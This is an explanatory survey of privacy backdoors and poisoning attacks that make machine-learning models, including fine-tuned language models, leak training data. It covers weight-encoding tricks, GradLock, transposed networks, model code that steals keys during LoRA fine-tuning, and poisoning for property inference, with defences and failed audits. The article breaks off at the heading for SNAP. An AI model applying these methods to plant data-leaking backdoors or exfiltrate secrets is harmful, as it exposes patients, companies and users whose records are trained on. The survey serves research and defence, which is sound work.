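# Poisoning and privacy backdoors that make models leak their training data

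## How models leak training data, and what changes when an attacker can interfere

A machine-learning model can leak information about its training data. Someone who queries a trained model, or reads its files, may find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, or recover part of that record. Most research on this leakage assumes that the attacker acts only after training is over. A smaller line of work, which began in 2017, studies attackers who interfere earlier. They may add records to the training data (poisoning), supply the training code, or publish a pretrained model with weights altered so that it leaks more of the data it is later trained on (a privacy backdoor). Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download one and train it further on their own data, so they depend on files and code from strangers.

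### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss for each, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. It then computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of nudging each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

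θ(new) = θ(old) − η · Σ ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss on an example x with correct answer y. The sum runs over the batch. For a language model, the correct answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Each example adds a term to the sum, so each can affect the weights. Because training lowers the loss on these examples in particular, an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was among them.

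Large language models are trained in at least two stages. Pretraining uses a huge general corpus and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller dataset, often a private one such as clinical notes or customer chats. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The popular alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), saves memory by freezing each original weight matrix W₀ and training two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold about 65,000. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Because the original weights stay frozen, any tampering in them remains throughout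 fine-tuning.

### Why models memorize some examples

Memorization looks like a flaw in training, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate models need some of it. A hospital's files contain thousands of ordinary pneumonias and perhaps one patient with a disease that nobody else there has. From a single case, no learning algorithm can tell whether that kind of patient is merely uncommon, in which case similar ones will turn up later, or a freak that will never recur. To do well on the uncommon kinds it has to fit the freaks too. Feldman measures the effect by comparing training runs with and without the example:

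mem(i) = Pr[model trained with example i gets i right] − Pr[model trained without i gets i right]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training set. Feldman analyzes a long-tailed case with 50,000 samples, about 17% of which are one of a kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%. The theorem concerns labels in classification, not passages of text, but it suggests that the people most exposed are those whose records are unlike anyone else's.

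The cleanest evidence for text comes from adding known passages to the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models, at 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions, some repeated up to 256 times. Memorization rose with repetition and model size, and fell when the same additions were part of a corpus five times larger. A model that saw the added text only in the first quarter of training no longer had it memorized by the end, while one that saw it only in the last quarter memorized more than when the text was spread evenly. Fine-tuning data come last and in a small dataset, so they seem more likely to be memorized, though these runs covered only pretraining.

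A model's capacity to memorize is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, and the paper mentions a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have been trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average example was in the training data. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand records is too small to provide this protection.

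LoRA adapters can store less than a fully fine-tuned model, but still enough to leak private data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small test model. An adapter with 550,000 trained parameters, for a model of half a billion, stored about 2.5 bits in each. That is roughly 170 kilobytes in total, enough for dozens of short clinical notes. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found less leakage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and sampled 1,000 passages from each. With every paper repeated 20 times, full fine-tuning produced paraphrases of training text in more than half the samples, and LoRA in almost none. But their attack only sampled text from a nearly empty prompt. Tan and colleagues planted canaries, which are made-up secrets used to measure leakage, and computed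 how much more probable training had made them. By that measure, ordinary supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Wang and Li's near-zero result for LoRA is therefore due at least as much to their weak attack as to the safety of the adapter.

### What an attacker may learn

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders use it.

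Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on records from its HIV clinic, an employer who learns that an employee's record was included has learned a diagnosis. Attribute inference means working out a missing detail in a partly known record. An insurer that knows a patient's age, postcode and date of admission could use the model to infer whether the record lists depression. Property inference means learning something about the dataset as a whole. A rival hospital might learn what share of the patients caught an infection on the ward, which identifies no one but which the hospital never meant to publish. Data extraction means recovering the training data itself, as when someone types the opening of a discharge letter and the model continues it with a real patient's name and phone number.

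Researchers report membership inference more often than the other attacks, partly because it is the easiest to score and partly because extraction often builds on it. In those cases, the attacker generates many candidate secrets, then uses membership inference to judge which ones were in the training data.

### Why results are reported at a false-positive rate of 0.1%

A membership attack's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it mistakes for members. Most attacks produce a score, and the attacker picks the threshold. A threshold that catches more members usually also flags more non-members. Random guessing gives equal TPR and FPR.

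Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, and 1,000 of them have records in the hospital's training set. An attack with a 10% FPR wrongly flags 9,900 people as members, so even if it finds every member, only about one in eleven of the people it flags is a member. At an FPR of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 99. If it still finds half the members, about five in six of the people it flags are members, which is accurate enough for the attacker to act on.

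Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, made it standard to report how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate (FPR). They tested the simplest attack, which flags any example with a low loss, on an image classifier. It guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0% of the members. It was good at recognising non-members, whose losses were sometimes very high, but useless for identifying any member with confidence. Average accuracy can also hide an attack that is dangerous to a few people. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user, but only the first does anyone real harm.

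Their attack, LiRA, corrects for the fact that some examples are easy whether or not the model trained on them. The attacker trains shadow models, which are stand-ins for the victim's model, some with the target record and some without. The attacker then measures the loss on that record in each group and checks which group the loss of the victim's model resembles. LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Estimating a false-positive rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of trials, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that following the textbook procedure would often mean training too many models.

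### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits all attacks on a single record at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that training is almost equally likely to produce any given result whether or not a particular patient's record is in the data. The parameter ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and the parameter δ allows a small additional difference. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) interprets δ as the probability that information leaks by accident.

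If S is the set of outputs on which an attacker would answer "member", the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which links it to the previous measure. At an FPR of 0.1%, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 7, the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε. Large values are common, and NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census.

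Small values of ε, which give stronger privacy, reduce accuracy. The usual training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise, which makes it harder to learn the rare cases that Feldman argues a model needs. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which private training lowered a house-number classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

The definition of differential privacy (DP) covers every dataset, including poisoned ones, as *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) points out. It does not protect facts about the whole dataset, such as a hospital's infection rate, because changing one record barely affects them. Property inference attacks target these facts, and NIST reports that several attempts to stop them with DP failed. The guarantee also depends on the training procedure adding noise, so an attacker who supplies the training code can leave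 the noise out.

### When the attacker can write as well as read

Security engineers have long known that someone who can write to a system can often read from it. Tramèr and colleagues give the padding-oracle attack as an example. Many encryption schemes work on blocks of fixed size, so the sender fills up the last block with padding in a set format. Suppose a server decrypts incoming messages and returns a distinct error when the padding is malformed, and an eavesdropper has captured a message but has no key to decrypt it. In one common mode of encryption, altering a byte in one encrypted block alters the matching byte of the next block's decrypted text in a predictable way. The eavesdropper can try different values for that byte, at most 256, and send each altered message to the server until the padding is valid. The value that works reveals the original byte by simple arithmetic. Repeating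 this for each byte recovers the whole message, even though the server never reveals the key or any decrypted text.

*Truth Serum* applies the idea to training. It defines a formal game in which the attacker adds data before training and guesses a secret afterwards. The poisoned examples correspond to the altered message, and the trained model's answers correspond to the server's errors.

An attack that needs only a few bad records and a chat window is much more alarming than one that needs control of the training code and a copy of the weights, because it requires much less access. The table lists the combinations of access, again with the hospital as the victim.

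| What the attacker can change | Then reads the weights | Then sees output probabilities | Then sees text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data | A partner clinic adds records to a joint dataset and receives the finished model | The clinic queries a service that returns scores | A stranger posts text that the hospital collects, then uses its chatbot |
| The base model's weights | The base model's publisher downloads the fine-tuned version | The publisher looks up the probability of chosen records | The publisher types prompts into the chatbot |
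| The training code | The author of a training library downloads the released model | The author queries the model with chosen inputs | The author types prompts into the chatbot |

The columns are ordered from most to least access, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can generate text. The rows can't be fully ranked. An attacker who controls the code has the most power, because code can load different weights or add data. But neither a poisoner nor a publisher of base models is strictly more powerful than the other, since the poisoner's records are present during training on the private data, while the publisher chooses the initial weights for that training.

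People usually call the first column white-box access and the other two black-box access. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, which is what a privacy attacker is trying to learn, so here the term means only the ability to read the weights. Recent surveys also classify attackers differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who manipulate training data, edit weights, distribute adapters, or upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) puts tampering with model files under a supply-chain adversary and assigns poisoned adapters to a different one. Both schemes mix what an attacker changes with what the attacker sees, but judging leakage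 requires treating the two separately.

Attackers have long used the same entry points to plant ordinary backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017 and NIST describes as the first attack of this kind, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The trained classifier then works normally except on images with the patch, to which it assigns the label the attacker chose. The attacker learns nothing about anyone's records. An attacker who wants the training data may not need the model to give wrong answers, which weakens some existing defences. Trigger-reconstruction defences, for example, search for a pattern that reliably causes misclassification, and a model that leaks data while classifying everything correctly may contain no such pattern.

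## Malicious training code that hides data in model weights (from 2017)

The earliest work on deliberate leakage assumed that the attacker controlled the training code. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a company with private data and little expertise in machine learning. The company downloads a training program, or pays for one on an algorithm marketplace, and runs it on a machine with no outside connection. The program's author never sees the data or the training run, and the company wipes the machine afterwards. The company then tests the model on held-out examples, finds it accurate, and either publishes the weights or lets customers query the model. Only the model leaves the machine, so a malicious program has to hide the data inside the model while keeping it accurate.

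Song and colleagues compare hiding data in model weights to using a covert channel, which someone builds to send a message. Ordinary membership inference exploits a side channel, which leaks information by accident. A covert channel can carry much more because it is designed for sending data.

### Three ways to store data in the weights

The simplest method relies on weights being more precise than they need to be. The models in these experiments stored each weight as a 32-bit number, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. Overwriting the last 18 bits changes a weight by at most about 3%. The malicious program trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts part of the training data, and writes the result over the low-order bits. Someone who has the file and the key can then read the data back without a single error. The capacity is simple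 to work out:

capacity in bits = number of weights × bits overwritten in each weight

One of the test models sorted newsgroup posts into 20 categories. For each category, it had one weight for each of about 130,000 words, or 2.6 million weights in all. Overwriting 22 bits of each weight made room for 57.2 million bits, about 7 megabytes, which was enough to store 70% of the roughly 11,000 training posts in compressed form. Accuracy fell by 0.11 percentage points in one version of the model and rose by 0.02 in another.

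Twenty-two bits per weight is far more than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured, because their networks had to learn the data by gradient descent. Here the malicious code stores the data directly in the weights, without the network learning it. Large language models usually have 16-bit weights, which leave less room, but two spare bits in each of 8 billion weights would still hold 2 gigabytes. The company can easily defeat the method by replacing the low-order bits with random bits, which destroys the hidden data and leaves the model working as well as before.

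The other two methods hide the data during training, by adding a term to the loss. One makes the weights correlate with the data:

C(θ, s) = −λ · |corr(θ, s)|

Here θ is the list of weights, s is a list of secret values of the same length, corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the term. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the weights towards values that correlate with the secret ones. If s lists the brightness of each pixel in some training photographs, the weights become a rough copy of the photographs. The attacker rescales the weights so that the smallest is black and the largest is white. If the correlation is negative, the resulting images are photographic negatives.

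The remaining method stores one bit in the sign of each weight:

P(θ, s) = (λ/ℓ) · Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

Each sᵢ is now +1 or −1, and ℓ is the number of weights. A weight adds a penalty to the loss only when its sign doesn't match its secret bit, and the penalty is proportional to the weight's size. Each pixel takes eight bits, so sign encoding stores only an eighth as many images as correlation does, but the recovered images are much sharper.

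Errors do more damage to text than to images. Song and colleagues gave each word a 17-bit number, so one wrong sign turned it into a different word. In a model that judged film reviews, about three-quarters of the words they recovered from the signs were correct. With the correlation method, 98% of the recovered words were correct, because it represented each word by 20 numbers and the attacker could pick the word that fitted best. However, the model's accuracy fell by 1.15 points.

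### Leaking data through predicted labels

All three methods require access to the weights. Song and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who can only submit inputs and see predicted labels, not probabilities. The malicious program adds meaningless images to the training set, with labels that encode private data. After training, the attacker generates the same images again, submits them to the model, and decodes the data from the predicted labels. With c possible labels, each image can carry log₂ c bits, rounded down.

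A classifier that labels faces as male or female has two possible outputs, so each query returns one bit. The faces were 50 pixels square, and the program recorded each pixel's brightness in four bits, so one face takes 2,500 × 4 = 10,000 extra inputs. With 170,000 extra inputs, about three times the number of real training images, the model leaked 17 recognisable faces, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point from 97.4%.

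The attack works because a large network has capacity that the real task doesn't need, and it can use that capacity to fit labels that follow no pattern. The extra images look nothing like real photographs, so learning their labels interferes little with the real task. When Song and colleagues varied the size of a network, the smaller versions classified real faces about as well as the larger ones but memorized far fewer of the false labels.

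The false labels in this attack depend on other people's records, so the malicious code has to read the private data before creating them. A stranger who only contributes records to a dataset could not carry out the attack, though it may look like ordinary poisoning because it changes only the training data.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Song and colleagues used a network with about 460,000 weights, which was 92.9% accurate without tampering. The error is the average difference in brightness per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

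| Where the data is hidden | What the attacker needs | Amount stored | Average pixel error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits, 18 per weight | Weights | 8.3 million bits, or about 1,000 uncompressed greyscale images | 0 | −0.14 |
| Correlation with the weights | Weights | 455 images | 29.9 | −1.80 |
| Signs of the weights | Weights | 56 images | 3.5 | −0.58 |
| Labels of extra inputs | Predicted labels | 50 images | 8.1 | −1.41 |

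Fifty images are a thousandth of the training set and take up less than half a bit per weight. Storing more lowers accuracy, especially for models with many labels. A network that recognised 530 people lost 3.7 points of accuracy when it stored 44 faces. With medical scans, even one recovered image would be a serious breach.

### Leaking the membership of every record

Leaking an image takes thousands of extra inputs because it contains thousands of bits, whereas a record's membership in the training set is a single bit. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, used this difference to reveal the membership of every training record at once. Their code computes a companion for each record, an image of random noise that depends only on that record, and trains the model on both. To find out whether a record was in the training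 set, the attacker computes its companion and queries the model with it. A very low loss means the model trained on the companion, and therefore on the record too.

A direct extension of the 2017 method to membership inference did only moderately well. It found 52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the model made about 16% more errors on its real task. Recovering an image only requires the model to label each extra input correctly, but membership inference at such a low false-positive rate requires the loss on the noise image paired with a member to be lower than almost any other noise image would get by chance.

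Chen and Pattabiraman traced the problem to batch normalization, a step in many image networks that rescales the numbers passing through a layer by their average and spread. Photographs and noise differ greatly in both, so mixing them distorted the rescaling for each. When the code normalized the two kinds of image separately, the attack found 99.8% of members on average across all the settings they tried, and the accuracy loss shrank by 70%. On networks with no normalization layers, a simpler version found 48% of members.

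The main experiments used 12,500 training images from each of five datasets, one of which shows tissue samples from colorectal cancer. The attack found nearly every member, and model accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average and 2.9 at worst. The LiRA attack found 13% of members on untampered models. The new attack needs no shadow models, because the companions of members stand out clearly.

The usual privacy audit misses this leak. An auditor queries the model with the training records themselves and measures how well an attack such as LiRA identifies them. LiRA found 12.9% of members on the tampered models, about the same as on untampered ones, because the tampered models leak the extra information only in their answers about companions. Chen and Pattabiraman then combined their attack with SELENA, a defence that trains a model to respond to members as it would to non-members. The audit now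 found 1.7% of members, while the attacker still found 99.7%. This kind of audit therefore can't rule out a leak if the training code is suspect.

The attacker needs an exact copy of the record, since even a slightly different one produces a different companion. Chen and Pattabiraman therefore suggest altering records slightly as a defence. The attack also increased training time from 85 minutes to 165, although a variant that used fewer companions at each step took 108. DP-SGD worked better than the other defences they tested, but it greatly reduced accuracy. Clipping each gradient tightly without adding noise, which gives no formal privacy guarantee, still cut the share of members found to 4.7%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 14%.

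### Networks that return stored images on request

An attacker who obtains the weights can recover many more images if the network learns to reproduce them. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, trained networks to run in both directions. A layer whose weight matrix has N rows and M columns turns N numbers into M. Transposing the matrix, which means swapping its rows and columns, lets the same weights turn M numbers into N. A classifier that turns an image into, say, ten scores can therefore turn ten numbers into an image when its layers are transposed and run in reverse order.

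The malicious code trains both directions together on the same weights:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖f′(eᵢ) − xᵢ‖

The forward network f learns to classify the image x as y. The backward network f′ learns to produce the stored image xᵢ when its input is eᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes the position i. The attacker can later input the code for each position in turn and collect every image. Amit and colleagues gave similar codes to consecutive positions and nearby codes to images of the same class, so that the network could reuse what similar images have in common. In one test, this nearly halved the error compared with ordinary counting.

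A small network stored all 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard training set. Others stored about 5,000 recognisable photographs from CIFAR-10 and 21,000 portraits of 800 celebrities. Image quality fell as the number of images rose. Amit and colleagues trained new models on the stolen images to see whether they were still useful. A model trained on the 21,000 stolen portraits scored 64.3% at recognising facial attributes, against 65.6% for one trained on the originals. For 4,096 photographs from CIFAR-10, the gap was much wider, at 61% against 79%.

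These images are also harder to erase than data in low-order bits. Amit and colleagues hid 1,024 photographs in a network by several methods and then added random noise to the weights. Noise far too weak to affect classification destroyed the data in the low-order bits but barely changed the images that the network had learned. They also proposed detecting the attack by running a suspect network backwards and searching for an input that produces something like the average training image. This separated tampered networks from untampered ones perfectly on four of five types of model, and almost perfectly on the fifth. The test only works if the network has stored many images and the defender thinks to run it backwards.

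Nobody can run a model backwards through an ordinary query service, so the transpose attack requires the weights. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, put the storage in the normal direction instead. They define a memory backdoor as a hidden function that links each index i to an input pattern tᵢ, such that

f(tᵢ) = dᵢ′

where dᵢ′ is a reconstruction of one piece of the stolen data. The attacker works through the indices, submits each pattern, and joins the pieces together. By this definition queries are enough, provided that the model's output is rich enough to carry a piece of data. An attacker can plant the backdoor through poisoned data or through tampered training code.

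### Hidden data that survives compression

Companies often shrink a model before they deploy it. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels (256 in the eight-bit version), and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Both wipe out data hidden in the low-order bits, even when nobody suspects it is there. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called GradLock to survive both methods.

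Before training starts, the malicious code copies scaled-down pixel values from training images into chosen weights near the network's output. During training it multiplies the gradient by a mask at every step:

gradient ← gradient × (1 − M)

M is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others, so training never changes the chosen weights. The network still uses them in every calculation, and the rest of the network adjusts to compensate. The attacker recovers an image by dividing the stored values by the scaling factor, which takes less than a second. Each pixel value is stored in a whole weight, so rounding the weight blurs the image only slightly.

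Kim and colleagues hid 100 images in each of several networks and recovered almost identical copies. Their standard setting locked about 49% of the weights in the affected layer. This setting could store 146 images of 64 by 64 pixels and reduced accuracy by about 0.2%. The network needs a wide layer near its output; with narrow layers, accuracy fell by 7 to 8% or more.

The evidence for GradLock's durability is mostly visual. After eight-bit quantization, the objects in the recovered images were still intact. After Kim and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights, the images lost some colour but kept their outlines and facial features, and after further fine-tuning they were noisy but recognisable. They compared GradLock only with the low-order-bit method, which failed completely. They did not test the 2017 sign method, which might also survive quantization because rounding a weight seldom reverses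 its sign, so it is hard to say how much more durable GradLock is than the best earlier attack. They acknowledge that one likely defence is to rearrange a network's weights, which could leave the attacker looking in the wrong places.

The GradLock study also tested whether people would notice the malicious code. Thirty final-year software students received a course assignment to train a model that recognises a particular person, along with code that contained GradLock. Their grade depended mainly on how well the model performed. The paper reports that 93.3% failed to detect the malicious logic, but it gives the same figure for students who ran the code without examining it and for students who submitted the finished model. These can't all be the same group, because five students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code. Only one student (3.3%) identified the problem, with help from an AI code-review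 tool, so 29 of the 30 missed it.

The students had little training in deep learning and good reason to trust code that came with an assignment. A hospital security team would presumably inspect the code more closely. But the study matches the situation Song and colleagues described in 2017, in which a non-expert runs borrowed code and checks only whether the model works.

### Stealing keys and passwords during local fine-tuning

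Fine-tuning a language model on one's own computers avoids sending the data to a service, but many models come with their own code, which defines how the network computes its output and runs whenever someone trains the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that this code can be enough to steal secrets, even if the victim writes the training script, keeps the machine offline and later offers only a chatbot that returns text.

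They target what they call high-entropy secrets, strings such as access keys and identity numbers that nobody could guess from the surrounding text. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

An attacker who can tamper only with the weights has trouble stealing secrets such as keys. The attacker must prepare the weights before fine-tuning begins, without knowing what the secrets are or where they will appear. One kind of weight-only backdoor teaches the base model to memorize and repeat whatever follows a particular opening phrase. That suits ordinary questions and answers, which often begin in predictable ways, but a random key may follow almost anything. Secrets are also rare, making up about 0.37% of the tokens in a set of business emails that Li and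 colleagues examined. The rest of the text therefore dominates the gradients, and the model may never learn the secrets. Even when the model does produce a key, the attacker can't easily tell whether it is real, because an invented key looks like any other.

Li and colleagues tested a backdoor based on opening phrases, and it recovered none of the secrets they had planted. The test was fairly narrow because the backdoor was designed for natural language. They did not test tampered weights that store whole training examples, so their results don't rule out every attack through weights alone.

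Malicious training code can search each batch of data as it arrives for tokens with the structure of a key, a phone number or another chosen kind of secret. When it finds one, it creates a numbered question and, while training the model on the victim's own examples, also trains it to answer that question with the secret. The attacker can later ask the questions in order. Each answer includes the secret and a short check value that depends on it. If the two don't match, the attacker knows that the model has made a mistake or invented the answer.

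The code has to repeat each question and answer over many training steps. In one experiment on medical conversations, the attack recovered 99.75% of the secrets with this repetition and none without it. Tan and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning already stores much of a short secret. The malicious code strengthens this memorization and, more importantly, gives the attacker a question that makes the model output the secret.

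For the main tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using LoRA. They planted made-up secrets at the density they had seen in the emails and counted a recovery only if every character and the check value were correct.

| Fine-tuning data | Secrets recovered exactly | Fall in the model's task score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 100% | 2.4% |
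| Email summaries | 99.1% | 2.9% |

The attack also recovered every secret after full fine-tuning on the medical data, and 90% of them after fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that quantizes the original weights to save memory. The code passed the automated audits that Li and colleagues tried, but model capacity did limit the attack. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for one with 8 billion. Adding more secrets reduced recovery more than making each one longer, probably because the model has to learn a separate question for each secret.

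Li and colleagues planted the secrets because public datasets contain few real ones. They also tested the search step on real Enron emails, where it found 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and about 84% of the passages it flagged were sensitive. They report these figures separately from the recovery rates, so the experiments don't show how much of the naturally occurring sensitive text an attacker would recover.

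DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced recovery to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model had to learn something new. Li and colleagues point out that the malicious code could switch DP-SGD off. They recommend that users refuse by default to run code that comes with a model, and remove keys and passwords from their data before fine-tuning.

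## Poisoning that reveals overall facts about a training set (from 2021)

Someone who only contributes records to a shared dataset can't read the other contributors' records, as malicious training code can, but may still learn something about them. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) was the first paper to study poisoning as a way to make a model leak more about its training data. In its example, several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company adds poisoned emails, then queries the finished filter to find out how many of the other companies' emails are negative in tone.

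An overall fact about a training set identifies nobody, but a company may have good reason to hide it. If its emails turn negative near the end of a financial quarter, it may be doing worse than investors expect. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, give other examples. A customer-service model could reveal that a business mainly serves people on low incomes, and a hospital with many HIV patients may keep the number private to avoid stigma.

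### Property inference without poisoning

Researchers have worked on property inference since 2013, mostly by comparing models. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether 40% or 60% of the people in a dataset are women. The attacker trains hundreds of shadow models on data with 40% women and hundreds more on data with 60%. The attacker then trains another model, called a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart, and runs it on the victim's model to get the answer. A well-known version, published by Ganju and colleagues in 2018, compares the models' weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so this attack sorts the neurons first.

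The method takes a lot of computation and needs the victim's weights. It also works only if the property affects the model. A spam filter that doesn't rely on an email's tone may have nearly the same weights whether 5% or 10% of the training emails are negative.

### How poisoning makes the model's answer depend on the share

An attacker can use poison to make a model's answers depend on how common the property is in the training set. In the attack by Chase and colleagues, the attacker adds records that have the property and gives them all the same label. The model learns to connect the property with that label unless enough clean records with the property outweigh the poison.

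As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the pooled dataset has 1,000 emails. The attacker supplied 100 of them, all negative in tone and labelled as spam. Spam makes up 20% of the other companies' negative emails.

| Share of the 900 honest emails that are negative | Negative emails labelled spam | Negative emails labelled not spam | Best answer for a negative email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (135 emails) | 27 honest + 100 poisoned = 127 | 108 | Spam |
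| 25% (225 emails) | 45 honest + 100 poisoned = 145 | 180 | Not spam |

The attacker submits a typical negative email. If the filter answers "spam", the share is probably nearer 15% than 25%.

In general, let p be the share of the dataset that is poison, t the share of clean records that have the property, and q the fraction of those records that already carry the chosen label, where q is below one half. The chosen label wins when

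p + (1 − p)·t·q > (1 − p)·t·(1 − q)

so the best answer flips at

t* = p / ((1 − p)(1 − 2q))

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, t* is about 18.5%. The attacker can move t* by changing the amount of poison. For example, an attacker who wants to tell 5% from 10% could use about 4% poison, which would put t* at 7%.

Real emails vary, and each email x has its own probability q(x) of being spam. The theorem that Chase and colleagues prove therefore requires enough emails whose best answer changes between the two candidate shares, t₀ and the larger t₁. If c(x) = 1 − 2q(x), these are the emails with the property for which

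(p + 2τt₁) / (t₁(1 − p)) < c(x) ≤ (p − 2τt₀) / (t₀(1 − p))

Here τ is a safety margin. With no margin, the range in the illustration covers negative emails with a 13% to 28% chance of being spam.

The theorem also assumes that, with probability at least 1 − β, training produces a classifier whose error rate is within α of the lowest possible, on poisoned data as well as clean data. If the emails in the range make up more than 2α/τ of all emails, the attacker picks the right share with probability at least 1 − 2β. The attacker must also be able to draw sample records with and without the property, from the same distributions as the victim's data.

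The attack therefore doesn't rely on memorization, and a model that generalizes better should leak more. Experiments on census data support this. The attack was right every time against a small network with one hidden layer, but only 81% of the time against one with five, which could overfit more easily. Training the larger network on 10,000 records instead of 1,000, and giving the attacker more shadow models, raised the attack's accuracy to 92%.

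### Tests on census records and company emails

In practice the attacker doesn't know q(x) and must estimate which records are useful. Chase and colleagues train a set of models and keep the records on which the models disagree. They then train shadow models on poisoned data with each candidate share, and fit a simple linear model to the shadow models' answers. The attacker sees only the labels that the victim's model predicts for 500 to 1,000 queries.

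The researchers tested the attack on US census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and on a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker always had to choose between two shares, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table compares the results on models trained on 1,000 census records with those of the 2018 attack.

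| Property and the two shares | 2018 attack: reads weights, no poison, 1,000 shadow models | Labels only, no poison, 1,000 shadow models | Labels only, with poison, 100 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: 40% or 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poison) |
| Black people: 10% or 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poison) |
| Random yes-or-no field: 5% or 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poison) |

The most striking result is for the random field. Chase and colleagues set its value at random in each record, so it was unrelated to income or anything else and did not help a model make predictions. The 2018 attack did little better than guessing on this field, even with access to the model's weights. Poisoning created a leak by making the field useful for prediction.

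The tone of the Enron emails was harder to infer because tone is not a field in the data and the attacker had to tell 5% negative emails from 10%. Across all the experiments on both datasets, the attack was right more than 90% of the time with 9–10% poison. Adding more poison eventually made the attack less accurate, as the formula for t* predicts. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the model's answer flips at about 42%, so shares of 15% and 25% would both give "spam". The poison also made the models predict the chosen label more often, which lowered their precision.

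### SNAP: using confidence instead of labels

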